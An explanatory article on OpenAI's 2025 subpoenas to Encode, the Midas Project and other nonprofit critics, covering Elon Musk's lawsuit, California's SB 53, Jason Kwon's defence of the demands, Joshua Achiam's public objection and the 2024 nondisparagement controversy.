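# Joshua Achiam's public criticism of OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and other critics

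## The lawsuit, the restructuring and the California bill, 2024 to September 2025

On 10 October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofit groups that opposed its plans. Achiam led a small team responsible for promoting OpenAI's stated mission inside and outside the company. That day Nathan Calvin, general counsel of one of the groups, Encode, described on X what OpenAI had demanded of him. Achiam wrote, in a personal capacity, "This doesn't seem great," according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article from the same day, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

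A subpoena is a legal demand, issued in a lawsuit, to hand over documents or give testimony. The recipient can object. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its corporate form. Encode had taken a public position in that lawsuit. It also sponsored SB 53, a California bill to regulate companies like OpenAI, and OpenAI's demands covered both the lawsuit and the bill.

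### Musk's lawsuit and the restructuring

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2025) claimed in a court filing that he left because the other founders would not let him control a planned for-profit arm or fold the lab into Tesla. They created the for-profit arm in 2019. Its investors could earn returns up to a fixed cap, any further profit went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. In 2023 Musk started a competitor, xAI.

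By late 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional corporate structure. Under the plan it described, the capped-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would continue to exist and would exchange its economic interest for shares. OpenAI wanted the change to make it easier to raise money. Training GPT-4 had taken 67 times the computing power of GPT-3, and rivals could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. In recent funding rounds, investors had insisted on terms that released them from commitments, or returned their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

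Musk had by then sued twice. He filed in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew in June, the day before a hearing, then filed again in federal court in August with a longer list of accusations that came to include fraud, breach of charitable trust, antitrust violations and racketeering. In November he asked for a preliminary injunction that would have frozen the restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She saw "no direct evidence" of the investor boycott that Musk alleged (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*), but she was willing to hold a trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, Associated Press). The restructuring therefore remained open to challenge in her court and by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose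 offices supervise charities. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, but the opposition continued.

### The bid and the counterclaims

On 10 February 2025, six days after the judge heard argument on the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, some of them not named in the letter. The board unanimously rejected the offer within the week.

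OpenAI responded on 9 April with counterclaims against Musk in his lawsuit. It alleged a long campaign of harassment through attacks in the press and on X, a demand for corporate records made while he was secretly building a rival, lawsuits, and finally a "sham bid" intended to scare off investors and complicate the restructuring. Its lawyers pointed out that the bid letter came with no evidence of financing. They also quoted one of the bidders, the fund manager Ron Baron, as suggesting on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The two counts, unfair competition under California law and interference with OpenAI's business relationships, both rested on the bid. OpenAI used the older grievances mainly to show a pattern of conduct that it wanted an injunction to stop.

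On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). California protects much of what people say in the course of litigation, but the judge considered Musk's publicity for his takeover bid too far removed from courtroom advocacy to qualify, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). She dismissed Musk's racketeering claims in the same ruling.

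The counterclaims put Musk's own conduct at issue, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to use discovery to find out who had helped him. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence from the other and from outsiders. Under the federal rules, a side may seek material that bears on any claim or defence, within the limits of what the case needs. Its lawyers can subpoena a non-party (a person or group that is neither suing nor being sued) without asking the judge first.

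The suspicion of hidden partners had some basis in the case of the bid. A court filing of 21 August showed that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing it, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta for its correspondence. Meta, which had not joined the bid, objected that the demand was too burdensome and that OpenAI should get such documents from the bidders.

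Applying the same reasoning to a small nonprofit takes an extra step. In the 127 paragraphs of its counterclaims, OpenAI never accuses Encode or any other advocacy group of working for Musk. A group that had criticised the restructuring but had nothing to do with the bid was relevant only if its criticism was part of Musk's campaign, which OpenAI would have to find out.

### Encode and the other critics

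Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. Five years later it had three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was still at university. It described itself to the court as a youth-led network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries.

Encode's link to the Musk case was an amicus brief, a filing in which a non-party argues a point without joining the case. Encode submitted it on 27 December 2024, a day after OpenAI published its restructuring plans. *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) explicitly supported only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped the restructuring. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The judge accepted it.

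Encode argued that the nonprofit, as a charity, had a legal duty to pursue its mission, while the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests and owe the public no enforceable duty. It also named promises that it thought would not survive the restructuring. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and Encode asked how a company answerable to investors could lawfully do that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also written in 2022 that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Encode further argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that no buyer could pay for if OpenAI was right about what AGI would do to the world.

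This is a natural position for an AI safety group to take, whatever it thinks of Musk. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the effort in the press release that Encode (2024) put out two days later.

The brief also stated that no party's lawyers had written any of it and that nobody except Encode and its counsel had given money to prepare or submit it. OpenAI later pressed Encode about its general funding, which the statement did not cover.

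In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief against the restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI replied that it was only giving its for-profit arm the structure that Anthropic and xAI already had. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, told the magazine that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. The judge declined to accept their brief. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, organised "An Open Letter to OpenAI" about the restructuring. He said many of its signatories were civil society groups of the kind that OpenAI had invited to its own "listening sessions" on the subject. Johnston's group had filed nothing in the Musk case.

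### What SB 53 requires

The second dispute was over SB 53, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that relied mostly on disclosure. In 2024 Encode had co-sponsored Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 took up some of their recommendations.

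California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers, including OpenAI, that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control.

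With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The whistleblower part is narrower than the word suggests. It protects a "covered employee", whom the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act itself. The disclosure must also go to someone on a short list:

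- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem

Journalists and the general public are not on the list, so this part of the law would not protect a post on X. The protection for covered disclosures is fairly strong. A developer may not use a contract to prevent them or retaliate against an employee for making one. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute. An earlier draft covered contractors, but legislators removed them late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million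 at the same time, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May 2025. After amendments on 5 September, the Assembly approved it 45–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the final text 29–8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, with an effective date of 1 January 2026. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis for the final Senate vote, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode as one of three sponsors and the Midas Project among the supporters. It lists several business associations as opponents and does not list OpenAI on either side.

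### OpenAI's letter to the governor

On 11 August, the day before the ruling on the counterclaims, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or had entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had, by its own account, just announced that it would sign the European code, and it was already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

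There is a serious case for the idea. OpenAI (2025) noted in a public post about the letter that state legislatures were considering about 1,000 AI bills that year. Fifty sets of rules for one product could cost a good deal without making anyone safer. Some tests of a model's danger need classified information and national security expertise that a federal agency has but a state lacks. Lehane also wanted to spare small developers duties that only large ones can afford, and he argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws that burdened their American competitors. The overlap was real at least on the European side, where the code already imposed duties similar to many that California was considering.

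The federal half was the weak point. The law firm Mintz (2025) pointed out that Congress had passed neither a substantive AI law nor the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws it considered that summer. So the national standard California would have deferred to was, for the time being, a set of agreements that companies entered voluntarily.

In the thread of 10 October, Calvin wrote that the letter was an attempt to "gut the bill" by waiving every requirement for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's lobbying, reprinted the thread. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors. His summary is slightly imprecise, because Lehane had asked for a safety agreement and not just any evaluation work, but his main point holds up. An agreement to let a federal agency test models does not oblige a company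 to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California, and Lehane proposed no check that the substitute was as demanding as the state's own rules.

The law as signed contains a much narrower federal route, which covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state act. Signing the European code does not count as compliance with any part of the act.

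Lehane was probably referring to that clause when he wrote on LinkedIn, around the time of the signing, that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version laid out a clearer path to harmonising state and federal standards. Calvin wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at the claim. The public documents do not show who secured which amendment, so OpenAI may have helped secure the clause, but its August request would have exempted it from far more. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later insisted that it had never opposed the bill.

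Lehane's post was one of the reasons Calvin decided to speak out. Calvin had received his subpoena in August, while the bill was still before the Assembly. He told Goldman that he had kept mostly quiet about OpenAI's conduct because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He published his thread eleven days after Newsom signed the bill.

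## What OpenAI's subpoenas asked for and how Jason Kwon defended them

A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena at his home on a Tuesday evening in August 2025, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Goldman gives only the month, but *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) places both subpoenas in early August, so Calvin's was probably served on the 5th, or possibly the 12th.

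On the evening of 19 August, Tyler Johnston's roommate messaged him to say that a man was knocking with legal documents, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, an article for The Verge. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm. Johnston was travelling in California, so he received the papers by email. They included one 15-page subpoena for him and another for the Midas Project, where he is the only employee.

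The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September. The passage thezvi quotes from its story mentions demands about Musk's role in founding Encode and about communications with Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin told the paper that no such documents existed. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know who funded these groups and whether their backers held stakes in its competitors. In remarks that The Decoder reprinted, she said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on that question.

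In his thread of 10 October, Calvin highlighted the demand about SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said one could perhaps have argued that OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had only written to Encode's corporate address about the group's funders and any contact with Musk.

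By 20 October at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas, by Field's count. NBC News arrived at the same number, according to Futurism. Besides Encode and the Midas Project they were:

- the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety nonprofit that Musk had funded in the past
- the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable foundation that had pressed California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets
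- Ekō, a campaign group
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The seven groups all opposed the restructuring, but only Encode, which filed an amicus brief, is known to have taken part in the lawsuit. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had not filed amicus briefs. Field describes no role in the case for the other three.

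### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon posted all nine requests for production on X, inviting people to judge for themselves what the subpoena was about. Each request is a numbered item describing a class of documents that the recipient must hand over.

| Request | Documents demanded | Tied to Musk, Meta or the bid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any involvement by Musk in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, with FLI added |
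| 3 | Communications with the same people and groups about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, with FLI added |
| 4 | Actual or potential gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any involvement by Musk in "An Open Letter to OpenAI" | Yes |
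| 9 | The bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes, and any other bidder |

The six requests tied to Musk, Meta or the bid follow from the counterclaims, though several are broad enough to cover people acting for Musk, and name Jared Birchall, who manages his money, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. Encode could have answered most of these six by saying that it had nothing to produce. It could not have said that about the other three, because it had funders and, as a critic of the restructuring and a sponsor of SB 53, a lot of material on both.

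OpenAI's request 7 sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including those about coordination with Musk on the bill. The word "including" made the Musk clause an example, not a limit on the request. If an Encode employee had emailed a legislator's aide about the wording of the whistleblower provisions, without mentioning Musk or OpenAI, Encode would still have had to produce the email. To confine the request to Musk, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to ask only for documents about coordination with him on the bill.

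Request 8 concerns the open letter on the restructuring and covers only documents about Musk's involvement in that letter. It is an example, within the same subpoena, of how to ask about Musk's role in a public campaign without requesting all of the campaign's correspondence.

OpenAI also asked about bills other than SB 53. Field reports that its subpoena to LASST covered documents on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, which might have barred the company's conversion to a for-profit. The veto came months before Musk's bid, the event on which OpenAI based both of its counterclaims.

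The Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he published it. It covered all of the group's funding, all its documents on OpenAI's governance, and documents on potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Johnston wrote that this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. He had reason to worry about the former employees, because *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report the Midas Project had co-published, drew partly on confidential conversations with people who had worked at the company. If the group had complied in full, OpenAI would have received the records of those conversations.

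### Legal limits on the demands

In May 2025, in an unrelated dispute, *Agrawal v. Musk*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California restated the two conditions for discovery: relevance and proportionality. Relevance is fairly easy to show, since a document can be relevant without proving anything on its own. Broad subpoenas usually have more trouble meeting the proportionality condition. A judge weighs how much the material would help resolve the case against the cost of producing it, and considers whether the party could get it more easily elsewhere. Lawyers who subpoena a non-party must also take reasonable steps to spare it undue burden and expense.

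Request 4 is easy to justify on this test, because a grant from Musk to Encode would have supported OpenAI's claim of a coordinated campaign, and a three-person organisation can check for one quickly. Request 6 is hard to justify, because OpenAI already held the records of its own governance and stood to gain mainly its critics' messages to one another. Request 7 is harder still. OpenAI might have argued that Musk was using the bill as another way to harass it, but the clause about Musk would have been enough to cover that theory.

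James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted even the narrower inquiry, telling Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit when the links were so speculative. His view seems too strict for requests 1 and 4, since OpenAI had pleaded a campaign of harassment and a judge had let the counterclaims go forward. Page, who also criticized the subpoenas, accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were well founded and narrow.

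The First Amendment also gives advocacy groups some protection against having to reveal their members, donors and internal discussions, because people may stay away from a cause if they expect exposure. In an analysis that he called amateur and wrote with help from GPT-5, thezvi cited two precedents. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule was not narrowly tailored to the state's needs. *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to Encode's situation, because in that case a federal appeals court applied the principle to discovery in a civil lawsuit. Once a group shows that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, the side that wants the documents must show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored and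 that it cannot get the information another way.

OpenAI would have struggled to justify Requests 5 and 7 under that standard. But the *Perry* court limited its ruling to private, internal campaign communications, so the precedent would have protected strategy emails among Encode's staff better than their messages to legislators. OpenAI never challenged Encode's refusal in court, so no judge had to decide the question.

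### Kwon's defence

Kwon answered Calvin on the day of the thread, and in a later post addressed Johnston's case and the wording of request 7. He began by writing that Encode was among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk in the lawsuit, and that it was odd for a safety organisation to take his side. He argued that a third party that "inserts" itself into active litigation becomes subject to standard legal processes.

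Encode's amicus brief made little legal difference. OpenAI could have subpoenaed Encode without it, and filing one does not make a group a party to the case or give it a party's obligations. Page wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time on questions of policy and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case and joked that he expected her to be subpoenaed next. A safety group's opposition to the restructuring was also unsurprising. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, said most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of it.

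The argument also did not account for most of the recipients. When Johnston objected that neither he nor his group had anything to do with the case, Kwon replied that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. By that reasoning, anyone who campaigned against the plan might be an ally of Musk. Page said that all the groups he knew had been subpoenaed had publicly criticised Musk.

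Kwon's second complaint was that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page answered that if OpenAI only wanted to know who was funding Encode's effort in the Musk case, it could have read the amicus brief. Kwon was right that Encode's wider funding remained undisclosed, but that did not entitle OpenAI to the information. As Page pointed out, nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. Whether Musk was funding the groups was a much narrower question, which Calvin and Johnston both said they would readily have answered. Johnston told Field that looking at his group's tax filing would have shown income of less than $75,000 in the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though, it says, it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

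OpenAI may have had reason to want documents and not just assurances. A secret backer would be unlikely to identify himself, and Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid without telling the public. That is a reason to send requests 1 to 4, and perhaps to ask about large donors with stakes in rival companies, but it does not explain a demand for the name of everyone who ever gave Encode money.

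The third defence was that subpoenas are "a routine step in litigation" and not an accusation. The technology journalist Timothy Lee wrote that he had followed cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought that phrase extremely hyperbolic, and he had a point, since OpenAI sued none of these groups and asked no court to punish them. But the requests could still be unusual even if the phrase was exaggerated. Grimmelmann said the approach might suit a fight between large companies such as X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, and he compared it to Musk's own litigation against nonprofits that had criticised X.

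Lee also offered a more charitable explanation, that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always behave aggressively and failed to supervise them, without any of its leaders intending to harass AI safety advocates. He was not sure that this was any better. It is a plausible account of how request 7 came to be written, and nothing public rules it out. But Kwon did not say that the lawyers had gone too far. He defended the requests as normal practice, which made them the company's position regardless of who drafted them.

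Kwon said that the "all" in request 7 is standard language, which each side's lawyers then narrow through objections and negotiation. He argued that critics who dwelt on that one word were ignoring hundreds of others that made the focus on Musk clear. Lawyers do often start with a broad demand and settle for less, but the breadth of request 7 comes from its structure as much as from the word "all". OpenAI's lawyers knew how to write a narrower request. In request 5, they asked only for "documents sufficient to show" Encode's funders, which lets the recipient produce a list without the underlying correspondence. Negotiating a request down also requires lawyers on both sides, and the recipient has to pay for its own.

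It is unclear how much the two sides negotiated. Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers, in which Encode's side denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection. Both accounts can be true if the exchanges came before the objection, but then the narrowing Kwon relied on never applied to the demand for SB 53 documents.

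Kwon's explanation of the deputy was more convincing. He wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its regular vendor, and that sheriff's deputies commonly work part-time as process servers. Someone has to deliver a subpoena by hand, and the deputy's visit did not mean that the police had any interest in Calvin. Kwon added that, as he understood it, the server had called ahead to arrange a time, so the visit should not have been a surprise. But Calvin told Field that he was so taken aback that he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night. The vendor's use of deputies also does not explain why OpenAI wanted to subpoena Calvin, Encode's lawyer, personally as well as Encode.

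Finally, Kwon denied that any of this was about SB 53. He said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only provided comments on harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI did stay off the official list of opponents, but its August letter to Newsom had sought a way around the state's requirements. Even if Kwon's description of that letter is accurate, it does not explain request 7. His own post also indicates that OpenAI's interest extended to the bill, since he wrote that the company had long been asking who funded Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53".

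### The August rulings on OpenAI's discovery

Calvin wrote in his thread that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. He was referring to rulings about Musk's bid. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers argued in a 26 August filing that OpenAI already had the bid documents held by Musk and xAI, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers answered that their requests were targeted and covered weeks rather than years. Musk's side had said there were few documents because the bidders mostly talked in person or by phone. OpenAI said this made it even more necessary to question Musk and his co-bidders under oath.

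On 29 August, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, had temporarily blocked OpenAI from further discovery into the offer. Discovery about any role played by Meta and Zuckerberg was also postponed. Field quotes a judge as saying that same month that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

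The judge's rebuke was about scope and weakened the legal basis for requests such as number 9, but it was not a ruling on Encode's subpoena or on any demand about SB 53. Calvin acknowledged this by saying the judge had criticised OpenAI "more broadly". In his reply to Kwon, thezvi blurred the distinction by writing as though the judge had admonished OpenAI for pursuing Encode.

### Objections and costs

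Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and produced no documents. Calvin told Goldman that the group had explained it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since". After such an objection, the party that issued the subpoena must ask a judge to order compliance if it still wants the documents. OpenAI did not pursue the matter. On 10 October, Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," although he also complained that most of the company's questions remained unanswered.

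Refusing a subpoena could also be expensive. A recipient has to find a lawyer and work out which demands it can resist. Complying means searching years of messages, and Grimmelmann said that asking a judge to cancel the subpoena can cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Page called the overall effect a tax on criticism of OpenAI, whatever the company had intended. He had worked with several of the recipients on an open letter against the restructuring, but Encode's experience supports his point about cost.

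Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from the questions her foundation wanted the public to ask about how much of the new company the nonprofit would own and who would govern it.

Johnston also found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and had not fully complied when Field interviewed him in October. He then tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project. Every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

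## What Achiam wrote on 10 October 2025

Joshua Achiam had been at OpenAI for eight years when Calvin published his thread. He joined as an intern in September 2017 and became a full-time employee that December, according to Local News Matters, which covered his testimony at the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Achiam writes on his personal website, *Just Josh*, that he worked mainly on AI safety before he became head of mission alignment. His Berkeley doctorate was on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of his research was on how to let such a system try things without doing damage while it learns.

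Achiam testified at the trial that Musk came to a staff meeting in 2018 to explain why he was leaving the board, and said he wanted to go his own way to move faster towards AGI. Achiam told him that a race would be unsafe. By Achiam's account, Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass", and colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." He was recalling this eight years later, and his testimony strongly supported OpenAI. Still, it would be hard to suspect him of siding with Musk, as Kwon suspected the nonprofits of doing.

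Altman put Achiam in charge of the new mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day that the company's technology chief, Mira Murati, and two researchers announced they were leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Telangana Today quoted Altman as writing that Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right". In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting models to do what people intend, but Achiam's team dealt with the company's mission. OpenAI later called the team "a support function" for explaining that mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. That description gave Achiam no say over what the company's lawyers did.

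### The thread

Achiam wrote his thread as a comment on Calvin's, and thezvi reprinted it. He began by saying he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He explained that he had lately been describing his job as something like a "public advocate", so he would be remiss if he kept quiet. He added that all the views were his own.

He then wrote that his opinions on SB 53 were "entirely orthogonal" to the thread and that he did not think it was the time to give them. He said whistleblower protections were important and commended Calvin for speaking up "in that spirit". The comparison to whistleblowing was loose, since Calvin worked for an outside group and had revealed only what OpenAI had sent him.

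Achiam did not object to lobbying itself. He wrote that OpenAI had the expertise and a rational interest in AI regulation, and that it should work on bills like SB 53. He also accepted much of Kwon's view of Musk, who he said was "certainly out to get us" and had an extensive reach. But he argued that so much about Musk was public that OpenAI could use that information to fight him. This does not quite answer the case for the subpoenas, because public material would not expose a secret donor. It makes more sense as a judgement that whatever OpenAI might find in the messages of a three-person nonprofit was not worth the trust it would lose by asking for them.

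Achiam's main concern was trust. He wrote that OpenAI had to earn it and could lose all of it "if we ever even *seem* to put the little guy in our crosshairs" (his emphasis). By that standard, most of Kwon's defence is irrelevant, since a subpoena can be lawful and routine and still look like a threat to the people who receive it. But the standard is hard to apply, because almost any legal demand from a company worth half a trillion dollars will look threatening to a small charity, including the narrow questions about Musk's money that Calvin and Johnston said they would have answered. Achiam did not say how to decide which demands OpenAI could reasonably send.

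Achiam wrote that the bar was "remarkably high" for a company with a duty to all of humanity, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, reacting to Calvin's disclosures, gave a more practical reason for a high bar. He wrote that OpenAI would soon have exclusive access to large numbers of AI agents able to do lawyers' work, so it had to show restraint before the justice system became a contest of computing power.

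Achiam called his colleagues talented and compassionate and said he would not be at OpenAI without its sincere commitment to good. But he wrote that such an organisation could still go wrong, because dangerous misuse of power comes from "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback" and can get worse unless someone speaks up once in a while. He called his own remarks "my pushback".

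This argument fits the subpoenas fairly well. OpenAI had a reason to ask about Musk. Asking about all of Encode's donors was a small step further, as was then asking about its work on a bill, and Kwon could defend each demand as normal practice. The argument also explains why objecting in October was worthwhile even though OpenAI had already stopped pursuing the demands against Encode, since an objection might still affect the next decision. It fits request 7, the demand for every document about SB 53, less well, because few of the people who commented on that demand thought it was borderline.

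Achiam did not call the subpoenas unlawful, and he did not accuse anyone of trying to intimidate critics, as Calvin had. He did not name any colleagues, discuss the wording of any request, ask OpenAI to withdraw one, or ask for an apology. His restraint probably made the thread easier for colleagues to accept, but it left the company with nothing specific to answer.

### The nondisparagement agreements of 2024

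Achiam cited as a precedent the crisis over OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements, which he called the company's "most significant crisis to date". Such agreements forbid a person, often a departing employee, to criticise the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers included one that lasted for life. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted the main passage on his blog. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Gizmodo, some had only a week to decide.

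Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, and estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Several other people working on safety left around the same time. One of them, Jan Leike, said that OpenAI had neglected safety and starved his team of resources, according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. Achiam, who stayed, wrote in his thread that he disagreed with Kokotajlo about many things but considered his refusal "genuinely heroic".

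OpenAI backed down within about a week of the Vox report. Altman apologised on X on 18 May, calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, and he and other executives took questions from staff on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released most of them from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover agreements that bound both sides, according to Quartz.

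Achiam remembered "everyone snapping into action to do the right thing." The record is less flattering, particularly for Kwon. He told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote, in a message that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. But Vox had also obtained a separation letter with Kwon's signature that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents too. The signatures make it harder to believe that the two men knew nothing about the clause, though they don't prove that either had thought about it, since executives sign a lot of standard forms.

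OpenAI corrected itself in 2024, but it released its former employees from the terms only after a journalist had published them. Kwon's team had already known about the provision for weeks. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents seem to have mattered more than the kind of pushback from colleagues that Achiam was now recommending.

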